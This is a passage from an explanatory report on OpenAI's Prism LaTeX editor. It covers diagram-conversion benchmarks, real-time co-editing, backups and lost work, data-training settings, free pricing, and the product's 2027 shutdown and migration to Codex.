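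The Hong Kong library got a much better result a month later, when the assistant correctly converted its screenshot of equations. Prism was still using GPT-5.2, so a likely reason for the difference is the size of the task, since a few equations contain much less to get wrong than a section of a typeset paper. But each test was a single try, and neither involved a diagram.

### Benchmarks for redrawing images

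During the launch demonstration, the host asked whether a benchmark for this kind of conversion existed. The presenter replied, "We totally need one." Some already existed, but Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the one closest to Prism, *Diagram-MMU*, in August. They named Prism as an example of the tools they had in mind and included its launch model.

Three other tests cover related tasks. *Text to Automata Diagrams* (Young, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used students' drawings of automata, simple theoretical machines shown as circles joined by arrows. *Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) had models redraw images in Python. *HistGramBench* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2026) used diagrams from old mathematics books and checked facts such as which lines meet.

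| Test | Images | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues, March | 20 hand-drawn diagrams | GPT-4o | 2.95 out of 5 |
| Periasami and colleagues, May | 539 charts, diagrams and other images | GPT-5.4 | 4.12 out of 5 |
| Bo and colleagues, August | 3,744 clean TikZ diagrams | GPT-5.2 | 51.35% |
| Tran and colleagues, November | 2,507 printed diagrams | Six low-cost models | 20% to 59% of the facts |

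The scores measure different things, so they don't show how much the models improved over the year.

The 51.35% for GPT-5.2 is an average of four scores. The model scored between 62% and 71% for the type, text and colour of the objects in a diagram, but only 8% for their position. An object counts as correctly placed only if its outline box overlaps enough with the original, so a commutative diagram with wider spacing could lose marks and still be right. Position errors matter more in a plot, where a point's position shows its value.

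GPT-5.2 also had trouble editing diagrams. When Bo and colleagues asked for an edited version of a diagram, the model scored 55.59% on the parts that should stay the same and 31.15% on the parts that should change. Seah's two failed attempts to have a label moved are consistent with this result.

Whiteboard photos are more like the students' drawings. GPT-4o first described each drawing in words and then wrote TikZ from the description. When people corrected the descriptions before GPT-4o wrote the code, the score rose from 2.95 to 4.65. The same model wrote the code both times, so most of the errors, such as missing arrows and misplaced labels, must have come from reading the drawing. The sample was small and GPT-4o was already an old model, but the rise is large.

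This suggests asking for a list of the objects and arrows in a sketch, then correcting the list before asking for the drawing. The benefit seems to come from the correction. On 300 of their diagrams, Bo and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's score fell 1.5 points when it made its own list first and rose 2.9 points when they supplied a correct one.

It is less clear whether access to the rest of the paper helps with diagrams. Young and colleagues got more accurate descriptions when they included the exam question the student was answering. But Tran and colleagues gave their models up to 1,200 characters of text from the figure's page, and on average it made no difference. Perhaps text helps mainly when it says what the drawing should contain, as an exam question often does.

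Depending on the model, 27% to 49% of answers for the old diagrams produced no drawing at all, and these accounted for most of the lost marks. The repeated compiling added to Prism in March should have prevented many of these failures. It's unclear whether it would also have caught a swapped label, because OpenAI didn't say whether the assistant compared its drawing with the original photo.

The tests gave different results for charts. Periasami and colleagues found that models redrew charts relatively well, and GPT-5.4 scored 4.60 out of 5 on one set of charts. Bo and colleagues found that charts were the hardest images after 3D shapes, because they contain so many small labels and markers. The first test used Python and had another AI model grade the pictures, while the second used TikZ and matched the objects one by one, which is probably stricter about small errors.

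Even when a model copies a chart well, it estimates the numbers from the picture. Periasami and colleagues note that a model can summarize a chart correctly and still get the scale of an axis wrong. An author who has the original data should plot that data instead of using the picture.

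## Working with co-authors and keeping shared work safe

Many LaTeX users choose an online editor mainly so they can write with other people. When somebody in the vitalnodo thread asked why anyone needs Overleaf, one commenter gave collaborative editing as the first, second and third reasons. Another remembered colleagues emailing each other files with names like `draft-new-FINAL-v4.tex`.

Programmers usually solve this problem with Git, but a third commenter found merging painful for nuanced scientific text. Git compares files line by line, and many authors type a whole paragraph as one line. If two people each correct a word in the same paragraph, Git reports a conflict that somebody has to settle by hand. In Prism, all the authors worked on a single online copy.

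### Inviting people to a paper

An author could share a project through a link or by inviting people individually. Anyone with the link could read the project but not edit it. To edit, a person needed a Prism account and an invitation as a named collaborator. OpenAI said it had deliberately left out "anyone can edit" links.

This restriction was sensible, because people forward links, and a stranger with an editing link could delete a section. But it made sharing less convenient than in Crixet, which let people share projects without registering. The view-only link suited a supervisor who wanted to read the latest draft, but it was a poor choice for confidential results, since anyone who received the forwarded link could read them.

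Invitation emails sometimes didn't arrive. OpenAI advised checking the spam folder, then logging in with the invited address, after which the project should appear. A co-author invited at a university address could easily miss the project if they used ChatGPT with a private one.

As of late May 2026, Prism was closed to anyone who was, or had ever been, a member of a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise workspace. This could easily exclude a co-author who works at a company.

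### Two people typing at once

In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised that co-authors would see edits, comments and revisions immediately. This is hard to do because each person's browser shows their own typing at once, before receiving anyone else's.

Here is an invented example. A paper contains the sentence "The rod cooled." Ana inserts "steel" before "rod", and at the same moment Ben inserts "slowly" before the full stop. Their browsers send these instructions to the server:

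- Ana: after character 4, insert "steel" and a space.
- Ben: after character 14, insert a space and "slowly".

Ana's instruction arrives first and makes the sentence six characters longer. If the server then follows Ben's instruction literally, it counts 14 characters into the new sentence and puts the word in the wrong place:

```text
The steel rod  slowlycooled.
```

One solution is operational transformation, which adjusts each instruction for the edits that came before it. Ana added six characters before Ben's position, so the server changes Ben's 14 to 20 and gets "The steel rod cooled slowly." Ben typed after the point where Ana made her insertion, so his browser applies her instruction unchanged and ends up with the same sentence.

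The other common solution is a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. It gives every character a permanent ID, so Ben's instruction becomes "insert this after the *d* of *cooled*". That *d* keeps its ID however much text Ana adds before it, and the edits can arrive in either order.

According to the research lab Ink & Switch, Google Docs uses operational transformation and relies on a cloud service to keep a single timeline of edits. Overleaf also uses operational transformation, according to *Using Yjs for collaboration in Overleaf*, a forum post by lacraft, a student who wanted to replace that method with a CRDT. The developer of another LaTeX editor explains in *How I Built LetX* that a CRDT was attractive because it doesn't need a central server to order the edits.

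OpenAI doesn't name Prism's method in its launch announcement, product page or help page, and doesn't appear to have published it elsewhere. Either method would have worked for a service that already ran on servers.

Comments need the same kind of adjustment. If a co-author comments on the word "cooled" in the original sentence, the editor has to record that the comment covers characters 9 to 14. After Ana's edit, the editor has to change that range to 15 to 20, or the comment will point at the wrong words or at nothing. Prism attached comments to passages in this way, and co-authors could reply to them in a thread.

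Neither merging method can check whether the merged text makes sense. Suppose Ana and Ben both correct "3 ms" to "4 ms" at the same moment. Typical software deletes the 3 once and keeps both new digits, so the text becomes "44 ms". In LaTeX, a command that Ana has only half typed can also stop the paper from compiling for Ben.

OpenAI nevertheless claimed on its product page that Prism "eliminates version conflicts" and manual merges. In the launch announcement, it promised only to reduce them. The second claim is more believable because a shared copy prevents most conflicts between files, but not disagreements between people editing the same sentence.

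### Version history, backups and exported copies

Prism had three ways to recover earlier work. Authors could try to restore an earlier version from the version history. By late May, OpenAI was also making backups about every ten minutes, for recovery after a fault. Authors could also export the project as a .zip file and keep it on their own computers.

If a document froze and then lost some of its text, OpenAI advised downloading a .zip copy first, then looking for an earlier version in the history. Downloading first makes sense even when the document is damaged, because the copy may include recent paragraphs missing from the older version. If only the formatting had changed, OpenAI suggested running Prism's code formatter.

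Comments had much weaker protection. The .zip file left them out, and OpenAI warned that their positions might not be recoverable after a fault. Without its position, a comment such as "This contradicts what we say above" can be useless, because an author can't tell which sentence it refers to.

The omission matters for papers with many authors, whose comments are often the only record of why they dropped an experiment or softened a claim. A safer place for important remarks is the source itself, after a percent sign:

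```latex
% Ben: we left out sample 7 because the sensor failed.
The remaining samples cooled at the same rate.
```

The remark stays in the .tex file and in every export. Authors should delete such remarks before posting a paper on arXiv, where readers can usually download the source.

### When saved work disappeared

Some early users reopened a project to find that their text had reverted to an older version or disappeared. OpenAI later explained on its help page that Prism had relied on an outside company's system to save projects, and that the system couldn't keep up with a surge in use. OpenAI then moved saving to its own system and added further safeguards.

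A fault like this is hard to notice while writing. An online editor shows new text in the browser immediately and saves it in the background. If saving stops working, the author may still see an up-to-date paper until the page reloads and fetches the last saved version.

OpenAI didn't name the storage company or give the dates of the surge. It also didn't say how many projects lost text or how much it recovered, so readers can't judge how serious the problem was. It did at least give a specific cause and a reasonable remedy.

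A separate fault made whole projects vanish from the project list after a refresh. It was less serious because the files were usually still there. OpenAI said the fault could occur during an outage at a provider and that the projects should reappear. If they didn't, its support staff could help recover them.

The move to OpenAI's own storage may not have ended the losses. In *Prism is full of bugs and inconsistencies*, a post on OpenAI's forum, maasir described making major changes to a document, compiling and saving it, and finding the next day that the changes and the chat history were gone. Another user had seen major edits fail to save properly. A reply signed "Mark G." suggested that a large set of changes might have made the compile or the save fail, and recommended smaller edits and frequent compiling. maasir answered that this missed the main problem, which was that work saved the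 night before had disappeared.

The thread is undated, so maasir may have hit the original storage fault or a new one. The advice to compile often helps find LaTeX errors but is weak protection against lost work. Compiling and saving can depend on different systems, so a PDF shows that the compiler received the text but not that the text was saved. After a long session, it was safer to export a copy and check that it contained the new paragraphs.

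### What happened to unpublished text

A draft can contain results that a competitor would like to see, or material that the authors have promised to keep private. heise had warned at launch that OpenAI could presumably view everything in Prism. OpenAI's help page didn't remove that concern, although it did answer some of the main questions:

| Question | OpenAI's answer in late May 2026 |
|---|---|
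| Did OpenAI train models on users' data? | Users had "full control" over whether it could |
| Did OpenAI keep logs? | Yes, for an unspecified period after requests, to improve the product |
| Could users choose zero data retention? | No |
| Was there a mode with no stored text and no human review? | No, but it was on the list of planned features |
| Could users keep their data only in the EU? | No, but this was on the same list, with no committed date |

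Zero data retention, an option for some customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, means that OpenAI doesn't keep the text of a request after answering it. Prism didn't have that option, so OpenAI could still keep data when training was turned off. Prism was probably unsuitable for authors whose funder or hospital required storage in the EU, whatever their training settings.

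Authors also had to opt out if they did not want OpenAI to train its models on their work. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training is on by default for personal accounts. To turn it off, a user opens Settings, then Data controls, and switches off "Improve the model for everyone". Training is off by default in Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces, but Prism did not yet support those accounts in late May. A researcher whose university paid for ChatGPT Edu therefore had to use Prism through a personal account, where training was on unless the researcher turned it off.

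OpenAI describes the limits of the opt-out in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The opt-out applies only to new conversations. If a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. If training is on, OpenAI may also use conversations with its support staff. This matters to Prism users because OpenAI asked them to send their .zip files when an import got stuck.

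These pages were written for ChatGPT and Codex, and neither mentions Prism. The March 2026 version of the second page, from when Prism was new, listed ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as examples of services for individuals. Prism was presumably another, since OpenAI's help page referred Prism users to the company's privacy policy. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in that policy that allows training on "Content you provide us".

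It is less clear how the ChatGPT settings applied to a paper. The settings mostly refer to conversations, but much of the text in Prism was never part of one. An author could write ten pages and discuss them with a colleague in the comments without asking the assistant anything. OpenAI's promise to give users control over "their data" suggests that the opt-out covered this text too, but OpenAI didn't say so explicitly.

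Prism's assistant used Codex from March 2026. Codex has a separate setting, "Include environments", for training on additional material from the user's Codex environments, and opting out of training in ChatGPT doesn't change it. OpenAI doesn't say whether a Prism project counted as a Codex environment, so a cautious author would have turned off both settings.

### A record of how researchers work

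The Substack essay *Prism: OpenAI's Play for Scientific Cognition* argues that OpenAI wanted data on the writing process, which an editor can record. For example, if a researcher rephrases a request, the model probably misunderstood the first version, and if a researcher catches an invented citation, OpenAI can see where its model fails. The essay objects that this exchange is unequal because researchers get a LaTeX editor while OpenAI gets training material it couldn't buy.

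Prism handled drafts and editing histories, since it had a version history and let authors choose which edits to keep. The policy allowed OpenAI to train on users' content unless they opted out. But these facts don't show that OpenAI trained a model on that material, and the company has not said whether it did.

Opting out of training may not have stopped OpenAI from studying how people used Prism. OpenAI said that it kept logs "to improve the product", which could include studying which suggestions people rejected, without training a model on their text. It didn't say what the logs contained or whether the training setting affected them.

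### When co-authors choose different settings

Each person has their own training setting, even when several people share a paper. Suppose Ana has turned training off and Ben has left it on. Ben asks the assistant to proofread the introduction, which Ana wrote, and the assistant also reads other files in the project. Ana's text is now part of Ben's conversation, where training is on.

OpenAI states in *Projects in ChatGPT* that it may train on a shared project, a folder of chats and files, only if the owner and every contributor have the setting on. If Prism followed the same rule, Ana's choice would protect the whole paper.

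But the rule is for projects in ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't mention Prism there. Prism's help page didn't cover co-authors with different settings. OpenAI may have applied the same rule to Prism, or it may have followed the setting of whoever sent the request, in which case Ben's choice would have exposed Ana's text. OpenAI describes no way for one author to see another's setting. The only dependable precaution was for every author to turn training off before anyone uploaded the draft.

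## Free use, the promised paid features and the closure

Prism was free from launch for anyone with a personal ChatGPT account. In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised unlimited projects and collaborators, with no subscriptions or "seat limits", so adding co-authors cost nothing. OpenAI said that organizations with ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Education plans would get Prism "soon", and that "more powerful AI features" would come through paid ChatGPT plans over time.

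### What "free" covered

OpenAI never announced a charge for Prism itself. It described a plan closer to ChatGPT's, in which everybody gets a basic service and subscribers get more.

If OpenAI had gone ahead with this, an author with a free account could have shared a paper with a co-author on ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month in the United States when Prism launched. Both could have written, commented and compiled, but only the co-author could have used, for example, a stronger model to check a proof. The $20 would have paid for a ChatGPT subscription, which would have included Prism's extra features.

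On its product page, OpenAI described projects, collaborators, compile time and compile speed as unlimited, but listed the AI assistant, "Fix with AI" and image conversion without that word. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches Prism, a Free LaTeX-Native Workspace with Integrated GPT-5.2* (2026) also reported no limits on projects, collaborators or compilation time. OpenAI's wording left it free to restrict how often people used the assistant, which was probably the most expensive part of Prism to run. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement, product page or help page how many requests were free, so an author couldn't know in advance whether a month of heavy revision would hit a limit.

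The launch announcement was also inconsistent about who could use Prism. OpenAI offered it to anyone with a "ChatGPT personal account" in one place and to "anyone with a ChatGPT account" further down. The narrower version was correct, and heise reported at launch that organizations couldn't use Prism yet.

### The cost of a five-author paper

Prism's free plan looked most attractive when compared with Overleaf's paid plans. In a review for SMU Libraries, Seah pointed out that Overleaf's AI features, which came from its partnership with the writing-software company Writefull, required a separate subscription in addition to the premium one. Overleaf gave free users a small daily amount of AI use, but Prism included its AI assistant and allowed unlimited co-authors.

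An Overleaf project's editor limit depends on its owner's plan, so one subscription can cover a paper with five authors. If each author who wants full use of the AI has to buy a separate AI subscription, the yearly cost is the owner's plan plus one AI subscription for each of those authors.

Overleaf's prices vary by plan, currency and billing period, so the example below uses invented figures: $200 a year for a plan that allows five authors, and $100 a year for AI.

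| Arrangement for five authors | Overleaf, per year | Prism, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The owner subscribes and nobody buys AI | $200 | $0 |
| The owner also buys AI | $200 + $100 = $300 | $0 |
| All five buy AI | $200 + 5 × $100 = $700 | $0 |

Real prices will change the totals, but AI is likely to be a large part of the bill whenever several authors want it.

Many authors would have saved less than this. An owner with four papers in progress pays for the plan only once, which works out at $50 a paper. Two people writing something short may manage with Overleaf's free plan. Many universities buy Overleaf for their staff and students, who then pay nothing. Authors at institutions without such a deal had the most to gain from Prism, especially if they had a long thesis to compile or many co-authors.

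Moving also takes time. If five authors each spent two hours getting used to Prism and another two leaving it, the free editor took up 20 hours of their time. Few people choosing an editor in January 2026 would have thought to count the time needed to leave it by December.

### Why OpenAI might give an editor away

In the launch announcement, OpenAI gave access as its reason, arguing that good scientific tools that were easy to adopt and widely available would let more researchers take part in science "across institutions, disciplines, and career stages". It also said it wanted to learn from the people using Prism. These reasons are believable, if incomplete. A doctoral student whose university didn't pay for Overleaf did get a better deal.

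But the sentence about paid plans shows that OpenAI also had a commercial interest in free users, since an author who came to rely on the assistant might later pay for a stronger one. Many software companies use this approach, but OpenAI didn't present it as its reason for making Prism free.

Free co-authoring could also bring in new ChatGPT users. Everyone who wanted to edit a paper needed an account, so an author who invited four colleagues could create four new accounts. Charging for each person would have discouraged those invitations. OpenAI didn't give this reason either, but it would explain why the company was generous with collaborators while being vague about the AI.

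eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes Prism for AI-Fueled Scientific Research* described the launch as part of an effort to dominate scientific research, which could in effect make ChatGPT a co-author of every future paper. Prism could hardly have achieved that, since most papers aren't written in LaTeX. The Substack essay on "scientific cognition" had suggested a different motive, which was to collect data on how researchers write.

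There is better evidence that scientists wanted help with writing. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. These findings are more specific than the usage figures OpenAI published just before Prism's launch.

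The study has an obvious bias. All three researchers work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor, and the scientists were enrolled in an OpenAI program that gave them free access, so these scientists were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. The study is also better evidence for ChatGPT than for Prism, because the scientists already used an ordinary chatbot for their reading and writing. This suggests that OpenAI could reach many of them without running a separate editor.

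### What became of the promises

OpenAI kept the free offer, but neither the organization plans nor the paid features seem to have arrived.

| Promise in January 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Free use with a personal account | Still free in July, although some people with personal accounts couldn't use it |
| Unlimited projects and collaborators | OpenAI still advertised both in July |
| Access for Business, Enterprise and Education plans "soon" | Still promised for "the near future" in late May, with no sign of a launch afterwards |
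| Stronger AI features through paid ChatGPT plans | No paid Prism feature on record |

OpenAI apparently kept Prism free after the Codex upgrade of March 2026, the product's biggest known improvement, even though running code and analyzing data cost more to provide than proofreading. Neowin reported that Prism was available to Free, Go, Plus and Pro users, and mentioned no extra charge for Codex.

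OpenAI may still have let subscribers use the assistant more often, as it does elsewhere in ChatGPT, without describing this as a Prism feature. Its product page in July listed no such advantage and no paid tier.

The ban on past members of Business and Enterprise workspaces, which OpenAI listed on its help page in late May, was stricter than the launch offer. For example, a postdoc who had belonged to a former employer's Business workspace couldn't use Prism even with a personal account. OpenAI didn't explain the rule. It may have had trouble telling personal accounts from ones that had belonged to an employer, but that is a guess.

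The delay mattered most to universities, because an organization plan could have given them Prism under the stricter data terms they already had for ChatGPT.

OpenAI was still promising these plans more than a month after it confirmed that Prism would close. The most likely explanation is that nobody removed an old sentence from the help page. OpenAI had probably dropped the organization plans by April, since it would have made little sense to add administrators, billing and data controls to a product that was due to close.

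### From Weil's departure to a closing date

On 17 April 2026, 80 days after the launch, WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* first reported the departure of Weil, Prism's main backer. Weil posted shortly afterwards that it was "my last day at OpenAI" and that the company was splitting OpenAI for Science among other research teams.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the company was also winding down Prism. Its team of roughly ten people would join the group led by Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, and OpenAI aimed to build Prism's capabilities into the Codex desktop app. OpenAI had added Codex to Prism 44 days earlier.

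In July, OpenAI's product page still introduced Prism as a free workspace for serious scientific writing, and an August copy of the launch announcement carried no warning of the closure. Users who missed the news could easily have kept using Prism, and a student could have found it on OpenAI's site that summer and started a thesis there, three months or more after the company had confirmed the closure.

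In a notice added to the launch announcement by 30 October, OpenAI said that "Prism will shut down on January 1, 2027" and told users to export their work. On 4 November, 窓の杜 reported that OpenAI would delete Prism's data after the closure and had a guide for moving to Codex.

Someone who first saw the notice on 30 October had nine weeks to leave. That is plenty of time to download a few papers, but it is tighter for a group in the middle of a submission, which has to agree on a new editor, move everyone to it and check that the paper still compiles. The deadline also falls on New Year's Day, so an author whose export gets stuck on 31 December may not get help from OpenAI's support staff in time.

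If OpenAI had already trained a model on a draft, deleting the project would not reverse that training. Co-authors would also keep any copies they had exported, which is useful if somebody forgets to save the paper but may be a problem if the draft is confidential.

### Why OpenAI closed Prism

According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Loses Three Senior Leaders as It Consolidates Projects Around Codex*, OpenAI said it was splitting up OpenAI for Science to place the work closer to the teams building its models, products and infrastructure. This explains why the team moved but not why Prism closed, because the Codex group could have kept it open.

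The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*, drawing on reporting by The Information, gives a fuller explanation. OpenAI planned to combine several products, including Prism and its Atlas web browser, in a single "super app". The later closure of Atlas fits that plan well. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026, told people to save their bookmarks and directed them to the new ChatGPT desktop app. Prism's users are getting similar instructions a few months later.

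Money may also have been a reason. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* describes the changes as an end to "side quests" as the company turned toward business customers. It reports annualized revenue of $25 billion and projected losses of $14 billion. OpenAI was also closing its video app, Sora, citing cost and limited computing power.

Closing Prism could barely reduce losses of that size. Even if each of its ten or so staff cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, the total would be $20 million, or about 0.14% of $14 billion. The staff also moved to Codex rather than leaving OpenAI. Running the assistant and the compile servers cost money too. OpenAI hasn't said how much, but a LaTeX editor needs far less computing power than a video generator.

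OpenAI probably closed Prism more because its attention was limited than because its money was. Prism and Codex overlapped more after March, when both used the same agent to work on folders of text files. Maintaining a second interface for academics, most of whom paid nothing, was hard to justify once OpenAI had decided to concentrate on one app for everyone. Weil, the executive who had wanted Prism in the first place, had also left. Low use could be another reason, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures for how many people wrote papers in Prism.

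### What moves to Codex and what is lost

Codex works on files, so the parts of a Prism project that are files can move easily. The author exports the project, unpacks the .zip file and opens the resulting folder in Codex. The rest is harder to move:

| In Prism | After a move to Codex |
|---|---|
| Source text, BibTeX file, images and style files | Codex can open them from the exported folder |
| Comments | Lost unless the authors copy them out first |
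| Version history and chats with the assistant | Probably lost, because the export is a copy of the project as it stands |
| Compiling on OpenAI's servers | Probably needs LaTeX on the author's own computer |
| Live editing by several people | The authors need another way to share the files |
| View-only links | Useless once Prism closes |

The Codex desktop app has changed since April. According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, people who update it now get a ChatGPT app that also includes Chat and a mode called Work. Their existing Codex projects should still be there. It's unclear how much of Prism OpenAI has built into this app, including whether it shows the finished PDF beside the LaTeX source as Prism did.

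The Codex app runs on macOS and Windows. In *Prism-style LaTeX/scientific writing workflow is painful in Codex CLI*, a Linux user who had heard that LaTeX rendering would come to the app objected that Linux users would lose it for good. The user argued that almost everyone in scientific computing has access to a Linux machine, even if it isn't their main one, and asked OpenAI either to keep Prism or to give Codex an interface designed for scientific writing in LaTeX.

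That request came from one person, but the loss affects more than Linux users. In January, Victor Powell defended Prism by arguing that researchers shouldn't have to become software engineers to write a paper. Some researchers who move to Codex may now have to do part of the work he wanted to spare them, such as installing LaTeX, dealing with missing packages and finding a way to combine coauthors' changes. Authors who already use VS Code and Git are used to this work and may find Codex an improvement, but Overleaf is easier to move to for groups that liked Prism because everyone could open the same page and type.

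A group can also use both Overleaf and Codex. One author might upload the exported project to Overleaf, where everyone writes, and use Codex on a downloaded copy for a large job such as changing the notation. That author then has to put the result back without overwriting what the others wrote in the meantime. This still means copying text between an editor and an AI tool, but now the author copies a whole folder instead of a paragraph.

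### Free ChatGPT for 200,000 researchers

While closing Prism, OpenAI was expanding a different free offer for scientists. It announced the program in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* on 29 July 2026 and planned to give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free use of its most advanced models.

By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 seats, but the first group had only 10,000 seats. It decided to choose among the applicants by lottery and put new ones on a waiting list.

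OpenAI raised its target in November. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, it promises free access for up to 200,000 researchers worldwide, including 50,000 new grants available first come, first served from 23 November. Each grant gives ChatGPT Plus to the recipient and up to two collaborators, so the new grants could cover 150,000 people if every recipient adds two collaborators.

The conditions are much narrower than Prism's were. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, an applicant must be a research faculty member or postdoc at an eligible institution and must have published relevant research in the past three years. The eligible fields are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics. Economists and linguists could use Prism, but they don't qualify for a grant in their own fields. A doctoral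 student doesn't qualify alone, though a professor or postdoc with a grant may be able to include one as a collaborator.

The grant also lasts only up to 12 months, and a collaborator who joins late gets just the time remaining. At the $20 a month that Plus cost in January, three seats for a year would be worth $720. That is a substantial benefit for a small research group, and it may be more useful than Prism was for anyone who wants help with coding, calculations or reading.

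It doesn't replace a free editor, though. For the five-author paper, one grant covers three people. The other two need seats from somebody else's grant, their own subscriptions or the free version of ChatGPT. More importantly, a Plus subscription doesn't include a shared LaTeX project where all five can write at the same time, so they still have to find one elsewhere and may have to pay for it.

OpenAI doesn't train its models on data that researchers share through the program's accounts unless they agree to it, whereas Prism users with personal accounts had to opt out. But OpenAI may study how participants use ChatGPT and combine that information with publicly available data. It says it will publish only aggregate results that don't identify anyone. *Science at the Frontier* is a study of this kind, and Liao and colleagues had more than half a million messages to study within about three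 months of the program's start.
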